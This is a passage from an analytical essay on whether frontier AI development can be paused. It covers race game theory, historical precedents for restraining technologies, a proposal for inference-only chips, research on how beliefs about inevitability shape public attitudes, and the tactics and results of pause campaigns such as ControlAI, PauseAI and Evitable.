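The 50 percent threshold depends on the made-up payoffs, and a more realistic account of the danger could raise or lower it. If racing together is also dangerous and yields 1.5 instead of 2, the threshold falls to a third. If it yields less than 1, pacing is better even when the other player is certain to race. But a reckless racer also endangers the lone pacer. If that cuts the lone pacer's payoff to 0.5 while racing together still yields 2, the threshold rises to 60 percent. So much of the dispute between Amodei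 and people who want a pause is about whether the winner of the race could benefit from winning.

The example also leaves out time. A developer that is ahead could pause for a while without losing, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long. Its follower starts six months behind and learns from the leader, closing about a tenth of the gap each month. The leader could pause for 12 months before the follower overtook it, and doubling the period over which AI takes off hardly changed this. But the modellers had tuned the follower to catch up in 12 months, so the result largely restates an assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also allows a 12-month lead and tests whether that is long enough for safety research to make later development acceptably safe. In one of its cases, even an immediate pause would need to last 35.5 months.

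Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, agrees that America's lead is far too short, but he doesn't conclude that a pause is infeasible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposed pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. In the example's terms, the opening pause is meant to raise China's estimate of *p*.

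Lifland's group also estimated the effect of Amodei's own remedy, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to improve later ones. They calculated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. If they are roughly right, people can slow AI development, but this particular law would probably not slow it by much.

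### Technologies that people held back

Past restraint on other technologies is only indirect evidence about AI, and its weight depends on how closely each case resembles AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), written in a personal capacity by an Anthropic employee, treats "capability restraint" as an ability, like the ability to evaluate risks. This seems the right way to think about the historical record, because societies have had much of this ability in some cases and very little in others.

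Human reproductive cloning is the clearest example of a technology that countries have stopped. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and dozens of countries then banned cloning people. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so human cloning is probably biologically possible, yet nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. This shows that scientists in competing countries can all refrain from doing something for decades. But cloning a person is risky for the child, disgusts most people, and offers hardly any money or military power, whereas AI offers a great deal of both.

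Weapons are a closer comparison to AI, because armies wanted them. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had made wide use of them. Those lasers were a minor weapon that generals could do without, but biological weapons were a more serious prospect. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and a treaty banning them came into force in 1975. The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it by running a huge programme until the early 1990s. This is a strong precedent for the worry that a country could evade an AI ban by hiding a data centre. Even so, the United States did not restart its own programme, and most countries never built biological weapons.

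Nuclear weapons are probably the closest parallel to AI, since both could give countries power over their rivals and both depend on scarce materials that inspectors can track. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade, but only nine have it today. The treaties that helped keep that number low mostly stopped the bomb from spreading and left the leading powers free to improve their arsenals, whereas a pause on AI would have to restrain the leaders.

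Attempts to restrain the leading nuclear powers had a worse record. In 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb. Truman went ahead, and the Soviet Union, which was already working on one, soon followed. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This is about the most direct historical support for the claim that stopping alone is futile. In 1958 the nuclear powers stopped testing by informal agreement, and the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961. Two years later they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but not underground, because they could not agree on inspections. If restrictions on AI also depend on what each side can detect, the most promising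 target is probably very large training runs, which need very large data centres.

The geoengineering trial was much smaller. Researchers at Harvard wanted to release a little chalk dust high in the atmosphere to learn whether particles could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They planned a first balloon flight in Sweden in 2021, only to test the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, objected along with environmental groups, and the flight did not take place. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. Campaigners with no military or commercial power had stopped an experiment that prominent scientists wanted to do. But the project had no customers or investors, and stopping it did not stop the technology. In the meantime, a small American company had begun releasing sulphur from balloons without asking anyone.

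*Against Coercion* (2026) concludes that every effort so far to slow AI development has failed. Its main example is the 2023 open letter asking for a pause, which did not bring one about. The letter's failure is fair evidence that asking is not enough, but it doesn't show much about whether a law would work, because no government had tried to impose a pause.

### Is China in the same race?

The example of the two developers assumed that both want the same thing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher mentioned earlier who called the race for dominance a fiction, doubts that the United States and China do. He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by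 US-associated actors".

Chinese policy gives him some support. China's "AI Plus" plan, published by the government in August 2025, focuses on getting industry, science and public services to use AI, and sets adoption targets. In September 2026, Hsiao reported, President Xi used a summit in New Delhi to offer developing countries a Chinese-led network for open-source AI. This looks more like a bid for customers and influence than part of a secret race to build superintelligence, though a government in such a race might well do the same.

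People who think China is racing can point to its companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate aim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan for AI, and a report that officials had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. A plan for using AI in factories and hospitals doesn't show what a government would do if one of its companies came close to superintelligence.

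Beijing's reaction to the American talk of slowing down can be read in two ways. According to Kahan (2026), in Ynet's *Silicon Valley wants to curb AI*, it accused the Americans of a hypocritical Cold War tactic. China may intend to keep racing, or it may just as easily suspect a plan to keep it in second place. That suspicion would be understandable, since Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The two governments are talking, however. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House agreed on with China.

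The United States has not behaved entirely like a country in a race either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it saw itself in a contest for survival. All this fits best with the view that Chinese companies compete hard while their government mainly wants AI to be widely used. If so, the Chinese government would give up less under a ban on superintelligence than American speakers tend to assume, and a deal would be easier to reach.

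But China could still join a race because Americans believe it is already in one. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had evidence that the Germans were nowhere near building one, but the work continued, although one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left.

### A pause built into the chips

Verification is the obstacle that has received the most technical work, and a 2026 proposal for a "hardwired pause" is meant to make much of that verification unnecessary. Krueger (2026) described the proposal in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, after he and a team of 26 researchers had set it out in a paper. David Krueger teaches at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a non-profit that warns the public about AI.

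The proposal relies on the difference between training, which creates a model or makes it more capable, and inference, which means running a finished one. Today's AI chips can do both. Under a hardwired pause, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. People could keep using the AI they have, but anyone who stole or smuggled the new chips could not use them to build more advanced AI. Governments would also have to find and control the chips that already exist. Krueger writes that the team's analysis suggests governments could do this for more than 99.9 percent of those chips.

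The supply chain is the best argument that AI development can be stopped. In an earlier blog post, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, Krueger pointed out that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. China's best manufacturer is well behind, so governments would need to watch only a few factories. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, 2026) also starts from bottlenecks in the chip supply chain to explain how a pause could work.

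The figure of 99.9 percent is harder to assess. If the world had, say, 30 million AI chips, 0.1 percent would be 30,000. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter chip controls, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 alone. The 99.9 percent figure and the smuggling estimate could both be right, because smuggled chips may later turn up in data centres, which are hard to hide. But the number of missing chips matters more than the percentage. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments could probably detect every relevant data centre as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. In that case, 30,000 hidden chips would be too few, but 140,000 would be enough if somebody could gather them in one place.

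Better algorithms would lower that requirement, and people could still invent them using chips that only run models. Approved models can also help with AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* discusses checking what people ask such models to do, but running a model takes so few chips that inspectors would have to monitor virtually all chips to be confident in those checks.

The new chips would also take time to design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this a central unresolved constraint on all such schemes, because hardware takes years to design and longer to replace what people already own. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt, considered an extreme version in which the manufacturer builds one particular model into the chip itself.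 MIRI judged this possible in theory but extremely restrictive, and pointed out that the design of leading models keeps changing. Krueger's chips would presumably be more flexible, which would make them more useful but also give engineers more chance of finding a way to train models on them.

Smuggling would continue too. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* compares a ban to a large tax, which people will pay if the profit is big enough. Under a hardwired pause, old chips that could still train models would become more valuable every year. This seems a strong objection to the claim that a ban could be perfect, but a pause doesn't need to be perfect if a rival can't assemble enough chips to catch up.

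Some critics object more to the enforcement itself than to the gaps in it. At a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin (2026) in *DealBook AGI panel*. Krueger had already argued roughly the reverse in his blog post. He admitted that governments might have to monitor people who used to work in the chip industry, but not everybody. He fears that mass surveillance will come if nobody acts, because dangerous AI will get cheaper until governments feel they must watch every computer. Hodak's worry becomes more serious as dangerous AI requires less computing power, so Krueger may be right about a ban in the near term and Hodak about a later one.

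Krueger concedes that his approach becomes less effective with time, as chips spread and models improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues more generally that governments could lose the option of restraining AI if they lose track of the hardware. It recommends chips that report their own location, and renting out computing power instead of selling chips to many small buyers. If this is right, a pause could be feasible in 2027 but not some years later, and the claim that nobody can stop AI might become true because governments believed it.

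### Forecasts and views of history

People on both sides of the debate over pausing AI usually assume that, without a pause, it will keep advancing to superintelligence. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines where this confidence comes from. It divides forecasters into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not, and argues that the two camps disagree mainly about how history works and much less about the technology.

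Such confidence is older than computers. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams concluded from the growth of coal extraction that progress was accelerating according to a law, and predicted that it would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence was certain to arrive, although nobody could yet predict how. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later argued that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but that a faster-growing one always takes over, so overall progress never slows. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that overall progress will level off too. In 2005 he applied the same method to the internet and predicted that about 72 percent of Americans would end up using it, but over 90 percent now do.

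Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who calls AGI certain has to be sure that intelligence doesn't depend on biology, that long-run patterns in history will hold, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Surveys of experts don't provide that certainty. In the polls behind Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* (2014), only 31 percent of those asked replied, and about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run.

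The skeptics' case looks much weaker than it did in January 2025, when Fisher and Severini gave some weight to economists who expected AI to run into diminishing returns. AI has since overtaken people in one field after another, and someone who forecast rapid progress from the trend alone would have been largely right.

Their argument is stronger when applied to the question of stopping. A curve of past progress records what people chose to pay for, and extending it assumes that they will keep paying. The curve's accuracy so far doesn't show that a government would be unable to interrupt progress. Vinge seems to have seen this gap, because in 1993 he added that the advantages of superhuman AI were so great that nobody would hold back from trying to get it first. Fisher and Severini answer that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that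 it was. In the example of the two developers, a forecaster who persuades each that the other will race causes both to race, and will then appear to have been right.

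## Does believing that AI is inevitable change what people do?

Campaigners think belief in inevitability matters among the general public too, because people who think nobody can stop AI won't try. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* reports that the public-interest groups the Fund supports count the dominant stories about AI among their biggest obstacles. These stories include the claims that AI is "inevitable progress", that regulation stifles innovation and that AI can "solve" national security.

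This is good evidence of what campaigners believe, but it doesn't show how much of their difficulty comes from the inevitability claim. The campaigners also partly blamed themselves. In interviews, roundtables and a survey, they said that civil society had criticised the harms of AI without offering an alternative, and that this created fatalism and apathy. If they are right, people could be fatalistic about AI without any company head having told them that it was inevitable. (The fund is also starting a €2 million programme to help groups change these stories, so it has some stake in the idea that stories matter.)

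The inevitability claim could discourage people from opposing AI in two ways. They might decide that AI isn't so bad, or they might still dislike it but think opposing it is a waste of effort. Psychologists who run experiments on expected outcomes have mostly studied the first effect, while Benford's peace activists had the second problem.

### Making peace with what is coming

People sometimes talk themselves into liking what they expect to get, which psychologists call rationalisation. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, looked for it in the week before the American presidential election of 2000. They approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University, and showed each person a forecast supposedly made by leading experts. The researchers had invented five versions, ranging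 from a 51–43 percent win for Al Gore to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be on a scale from 1 to 9.

Republicans and Democrats rated a candidate more highly when he seemed more likely to win, even if they opposed him. However, Democrats' ratings of Bush rose only modestly, and that result fell just short of statistical significance. Independents and undecided voters did not show this pattern, perhaps because they cared less about who won.

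An election forecast also shows whom other people prefer, so the partisans may just have been going along with the majority. To rule this out, the researchers told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a change in tuition fees. Some students read about a very large increase or cut, and others about a very small one. Students minded a large increase less when it seemed more likely, and found a large cut less attractive when it seemed less likely. The stated chance did not affect how they felt about small changes.

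If people respond to AI in the same way, an executive who says that it is coming regardless might soften the views of people who are worried about it, but would have little effect on people who don't care. Even the worried might not change sides, because students still preferred fee cuts to fee increases however likely either was. The experiments also measured only how much people liked an outcome, and nobody in them had a chance to campaign against the fee increase.

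Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, later studied what happens when an expected change arrives. Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reported three field studies, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. In San Francisco, people surveyed on the Tuesday after the city banned sales of plastic water bottles were more positive about the ban than people surveyed on the Tuesday before. Smokers in Ontario, asked again after a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had previously reported. Americans became more positive about Donald Trump's presidency in the three days after his first inauguration, including those who had wanted someone else to win and those who thought he had performed badly at the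 ceremony.

Because these were real events, the results are more relevant to politics than results from studies using invented forecasts, but Laurin couldn't randomly assign people to them. San Franciscans may have liked the bottle ban better after a few days because it turned out to be little trouble. The association's summary gives the direction of the changes but not their size.

Laurin's results suggest that forecasts of superintelligence would do less to reconcile people to AI than having a chatbot at work every day. They also suggest that a pause in AI development would become more popular once it took effect. Two of the three changes she studied were government bans, and she concluded that polls overestimate how much opposition a new policy will face. So rationalisation favours whatever is already in place, which is currently continued development.

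The size of this effect probably varies a good deal between issues. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while attitudes to same-sex marriage moved less after the Supreme Court legalised it.

Direct replications of Kay's and Laurin's studies are hard to find. In 1991, psychologists William and Claire McGuire looked for rationalisation and found none. Kay and colleagues suggest that the McGuires asked about events too trivial to need rationalising, such as more expensive tickets for sports matches. This explanation is reasonable, but they came up with it after seeing the result. Kay and colleagues also based their prediction partly on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. In a classic dissonance experiment,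 people who agree to argue against their own opinion then shift towards the position they argued for. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat that experiment, which failed. The experiment was about people's own behaviour, so the failed replication doesn't refute Kay's finding, but it is a reason to treat that finding as tentative.

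### When people resist instead

An old rival prediction, called reactance, is that people value a freedom more when someone threatens to take it away. If so, telling people that AI will take over their work whether they like it or not might make them angrier and more determined to stop it.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's response to a restriction depends on whether they think it can still be avoided. They told 76 undergraduates that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more, a second read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third read that the limits would fall if a majority of officials voted for it, which was likely. Compared with the first group, students who thought the change was certain viewed it more favourably, and those who thought it was only likely viewed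 it less favourably. The two shifts were about equally large among frequent drivers, and neither appeared among students who rarely drove.

The second experiment presented 258 Americans with a ban on using a phone while driving. They said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them when the ban was certain to apply to them, and more when officials might still vote it down, even if the chance of that was "quite small". Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India.

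These experiments were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. Their results are also hard to reconcile with those of the tuition study, which Kay also worked on. Students who saw an 80 percent chance of a large fee increase minded it less than students who saw a 20 percent chance, whereas drivers who thought a ban very likely resented it more than drivers who had heard of no ban. The difference may arise because the drivers were about to lose a freedom and the students only money, but nobody has shown this.

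If the 2012 result holds for AI, telling people that AI is unstoppable should encourage acceptance, while telling them it is very hard to stop should encourage resistance. A campaigner would then only have to convince people that a pause is possible, not that it is likely. Laurin and colleagues speculate that something similar happened in the Arab uprisings of 2011, when people who had put up with their rulers saw neighbouring regimes fall. They also think that some impositions may be too abhorrent for anyone to rationalise, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages. The risk of human extinction might well belong in that category. An employer's order to use a chatbot is much closer to a speed limit, so staff could probably rationalise it.

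### Tests on AI and its regulation

Many people expect powerful AI and still want to restrain it, which is the plainest reason to doubt that belief in inevitability makes people passive. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Very few thought AI would never match or surpass human experts, and half expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards. Yet nearly three-quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated. Given these numbers, most of the people who want slow development must also expect advanced AI.

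So expecting AI doesn't stop people from telling pollsters they want regulation. But the survey can't show whether they would want it more, or do more to get it, if they thought the outcome was still undecided. Expecting something to happen is also different from thinking that nobody could prevent it. To find out how the inevitability claim affects people, researchers would have to randomly assign them to hear either that AI can be stopped or that it can't, then observe what they do. Few such experiments seem to exist.

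Researchers have tested fatalism more directly on climate policy. In a survey experiment with 1,760 Americans, a fatalistic message about climate change reduced independents' support for the climate provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act, which was already law. This fits what campaigners fear about AI, although expressing support for a law in a survey takes no effort.

Other studies tried to increase people's sense of control over AI. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, saying it isn't conscious, and describing the people who choose the data, write the programs and use the results. In interviews and discussion groups, participants who had said AI might take over society began to talk about it as a technology that people control. The institute's toolkit for campaigners, *Communicating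 the Social Implications of AI* (2026), advises them to distinguish AI from human intelligence because this "reduces fatalism and fear".

The institute also ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. Some participants read a short message before answering questions, and others read none. According to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the messages were about what AI is and the bias in it. The questions about collective power asked whether society, government or companies could reduce that bias. Someone could be confident that bias can be reduced and still think that nobody can stop companies from building more powerful systems.

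The method has another drawback for campaigners who want a pause. It makes people feel more in control partly by convincing them that AI is less formidable than they thought, and someone who has just learned that AI is a pattern-finding tool may see less reason to restrain it. FrameWorks regards fear of an AI takeover as a misconception and is glad to see it fade, but people who warn of a takeover don't generally claim that AI must be conscious to be dangerous.

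The best evidence on whether messages about AI lead to action comes from a much larger experiment, which varied how good or bad the messages said AI's economic effects would be. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The optimist predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation, while the pessimist predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions.

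| Statement | Wanting politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 percent | 45 percent |
| Optimistic | down 2.6 points | down 3 points |
| Pessimistic | up 6.7 points | no significant change |
| Balanced | up 4 points | down 3.5 points |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention but no more willing to sign a petition for it. The balanced statement moved support for intervention and willingness to sign in opposite directions. Only about 3 percent of the whole sample signed a petition on the website. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, they found no lasting effect on policy preferences.

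This is a reason not to treat a change in opinion as a change in behaviour. It doesn't test the inevitability claim, because the statements differed on what AI would do to the economy and how the politician would respond, not on whether anyone could stop it. Every statement also included a promise that the politician would act, which may have made some readers feel less need to sign a petition. If so, a message that left it to readers to act could have had a different effect.

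### Forecasts that builders and investors act on

Public opinion may matter less here than the beliefs of the people who build and pay for AI. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a sound bank can fail because its depositors believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The two developers who race because each expects the other to race are in a similar position to the depositors.

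Since the 1990s, scholars in the sociology of expectations have studied how expectations about new technologies affect what people do. One of them, Harro van Lente, described how promises turn into requirements. Engineers say something will be possible, funders pay them to do it, and other companies start work on it so as not to miss out. Anyone who then falls short of the promise has to explain why.

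Moore's law is the usual example of a prediction about technology that changed what people did. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years. From the 1990s the industry used the prediction as a timetable, publishing roadmaps of what each generation of chips would need and when. Companies that made chipmaking machines could then spend years developing one, confident that chipmakers would be ready for it. Chipmakers, in turn, feared falling behind if they missed a date. Moore himself came to call his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

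But believing a forecast wasn't enough to make it come true. Around 2000 Intel also expected the clock speed of its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade. Speeds levelled off at around 4 gigahertz because faster chips overheated. Moore's law needed a shared expectation, but it also needed the improvements to be physically possible and customers to keep paying for better chips.

AI companies also depend on other people's expectations. Investors who expect AGI pay for data centres, and the data centres let companies train the more capable models that the investors were expecting. The European AI & Society Fund argues that stories give technology companies "the money and power" to decide where AI goes. It points out that Anthropic's valuation soared while the company was warning that its Mythos model could upend whole economies. This doesn't show that the warnings raised the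 valuation, because investors can also see how many customers a company has.

This process doesn't depend on what the public believes. Voters who are sure that AI can be stopped don't interrupt the process unless legislators act, and a legislator who expects a pause to fail, as Senator Blumenthal did, may never propose one. The process could also work in reverse. If investors came to expect a pause, they would presumably put less money into data centres they might not be allowed to use, which would make a pause easier to arrange.

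## How do campaigns for a pause or prohibition answer the claim of inevitability?

Campaigners for a pause have been trying since 2023 to change what legislators like Blumenthal expect. Their first big attempt was the open letter that Bengio and Russell signed, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months and in a way outsiders could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the pause would not affect most AI research or any product already on sale.

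The signatories answered the claim of inevitability with precedents. They wrote that society "has hit pause on other technologies", and a footnote lists human cloning, changes to the genes that children inherit, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous to study them. These restraints have had mixed success. Nobody has confirmed a human clone, but a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, and the American pause on funding some gain-of-function research ended after three years.

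Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) recalled that more than 31,000 people signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, and that Silicon Valley ignored them. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the campaigners said the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and listed later developments, including hearings in Congress and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. But these developments also followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which would probably have prompted hearings without the letter.

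In October 2025 the institute published a shorter, tougher statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories want governments to keep the prohibition in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the technology, whereas the 2023 pause could have lapsed after six months without anyone proving anything.

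More than 700 people had signed the statement when it came out, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015. The mix of signatories matters more than the total. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

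Many of the same people endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition of unions, churches, campaign groups and AI researchers finalised in New Orleans in January and published in March. It repeats the call for a prohibition almost word for word, but as one of 34 principles, alongside others on child safety, monopolies and the legal liability of AI companies. In another 2026 declaration, The Elders, a group of former world leaders, asked more narrowly that no government permit AI that improves itself without human involvement unless people can monitor and, if necessary, halt it.

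### Briefings, marches and newspaper articles

The main groups mostly want the same thing, but they explain the problem differently and have different theories of how to win.

| Group | The problem | The remedy | Why it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Superintelligence could cause human extinction, and nobody knows how to control it | A worldwide prohibition | Most legislators have never heard of the danger, and many will act once they have |
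| PauseAI | Companies are racing to build AI that they can't make safe | A global pause supervised by an international agency | Organised citizens can outweigh industry lobbyists |
| Evitable | The race is reckless, and people feel powerless to stop it | An indefinite international moratorium, enforced through chips | AI depends on a few factories and a great deal of money |
| Pro-human coalition | Companies are in a "race to replace" people at work, at home and in government | A prohibition on superintelligence, plus many rules for existing AI | Left, right, unions and churches already agree |

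ControlAI starts with legislators. In Britain, about three advisers write to politicians they have never met, explain the risk in a meeting and ask for a signature. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how García Martínez, usually with a colleague, did this with more than 70 politicians by mid-May 2025. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, reports that 125 had signed by May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It also reports that nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

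lgonza and a co-author compared this with eight other British campaigns and judged ControlAI among the fastest. They belong to an allied group and showed ControlAI a draft, as they openly say. The speed looks real: Zero Hour, a small climate campaign that also asks parliamentarians to back a specific position in public, but relies on pressure from their constituents, needed five and a half years to sign up 246 of them. But Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, got 412 MPs to sign a motion and then got a binding climate law.

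The 125 politicians signed a statement that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. In it they called for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but not for a ban. A better measure of support for a ban came in September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit building or running superintelligence in the UK. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister to back it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

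ControlAI drafted that bill itself, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, which adds that private members' bills rarely become law. The government declined to support it, but Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, found ministers open to narrower measures on national security. ControlAI therefore has a bill and a long list of names, but no law. One reason may be the industry's greater access to ministers. By lgonza's figures, the AI industry had at least 530 meetings with them between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one.

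ControlAI's larger claims need more care. The group says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff. lgonza's May 2026 breakdown was 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices, so most of the people briefed don't have a vote. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea also says that the group's work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, and lists the witnesses, who included ControlAI's own staff, Krueger and two leaders of the Future of Life Institute. The list shows that campaigners were heard, but Canadian legislators might have held hearings on AI anyway.

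PauseAI starts by mobilising the public. It began in May 2023 with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and now organises in more than 15 countries. It has spent very little, and puts its total funds since 2023 at about $600,000. Joseph Miller, who runs the British branch, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only two people came to its first protest. About 300 marched in February 2026, together with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms of existing AI. In November about a thousand people marched through London to demand a pause, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.

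PauseAI UK hopes that its protests will keep doubling in size every seven months. Growth from 300 to 1,000 marchers in nine months is faster than that, but if the February march drew 500 people, as Pull the Plug counted, growth was slower. Even at the hoped-for rate, the branch would need nearly six years to get from 1,000 marchers to the million it imagines. Its core group is also much smaller than the crowds at its marches. In spring 2026, Miller counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would reliably turn up. Foot reports that tens of thousands signed up in September 2026, after warnings about extinction made the news, but signing up takes far less effort than volunteering.

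The branch's most interesting claim of influence concerns Google DeepMind. In August 2025 the branch published a letter in which more than 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the government's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release, but a couple of months after the letter it provided early access to the next model, Gemini 3 Pro. The timing suggests that the letter had an effect, and embarrassment is a plausible motive, but nobody at the company has confirmed it. Other claims turn out to be smaller than they sound. PauseAI UK wrote that screening a documentary in Parliament had helped to inform MPs and peers about AI laws. When a reader asked how many came, Miller said he believed it was two MPs, one lord and four or five staff.

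Evitable is the newest of the groups and has the least that can be measured. Krueger started it to reach the public through the media, and it plans to test messages and train other campaigners. Early on, Evitable was funding itself and had tentative promises of $40,000 from private donors. It was one of the partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* on 20 October 2026, when protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters and elsewhere.

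### "Not a force of nature"

Of these groups, Evitable disputes the inevitability claim most directly, starting with its name. Its core message is "AI is not inevitable, it is a political choice". Krueger wrote after the midterms that AI development "isn't a force of nature" but a multi-trillion-dollar investment in chips. Altman's sentence about a paved path left out the people who fund that development. In his founding essay, *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger wrote that AI companies need concentrated supply chains, unprecedented investment and government support to keep scaling up. Governments could withhold their support tomorrow and restrict the supply chains and investment.

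This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI will advance whatever people do, but a weaker one to Blumenthal, who only predicted that a pause wouldn't happen. Krueger accepts this, writing that the barriers are "political, not technical". His proposal for a hardwired pause is meant to lower one of those barriers, the fear that others will cheat.

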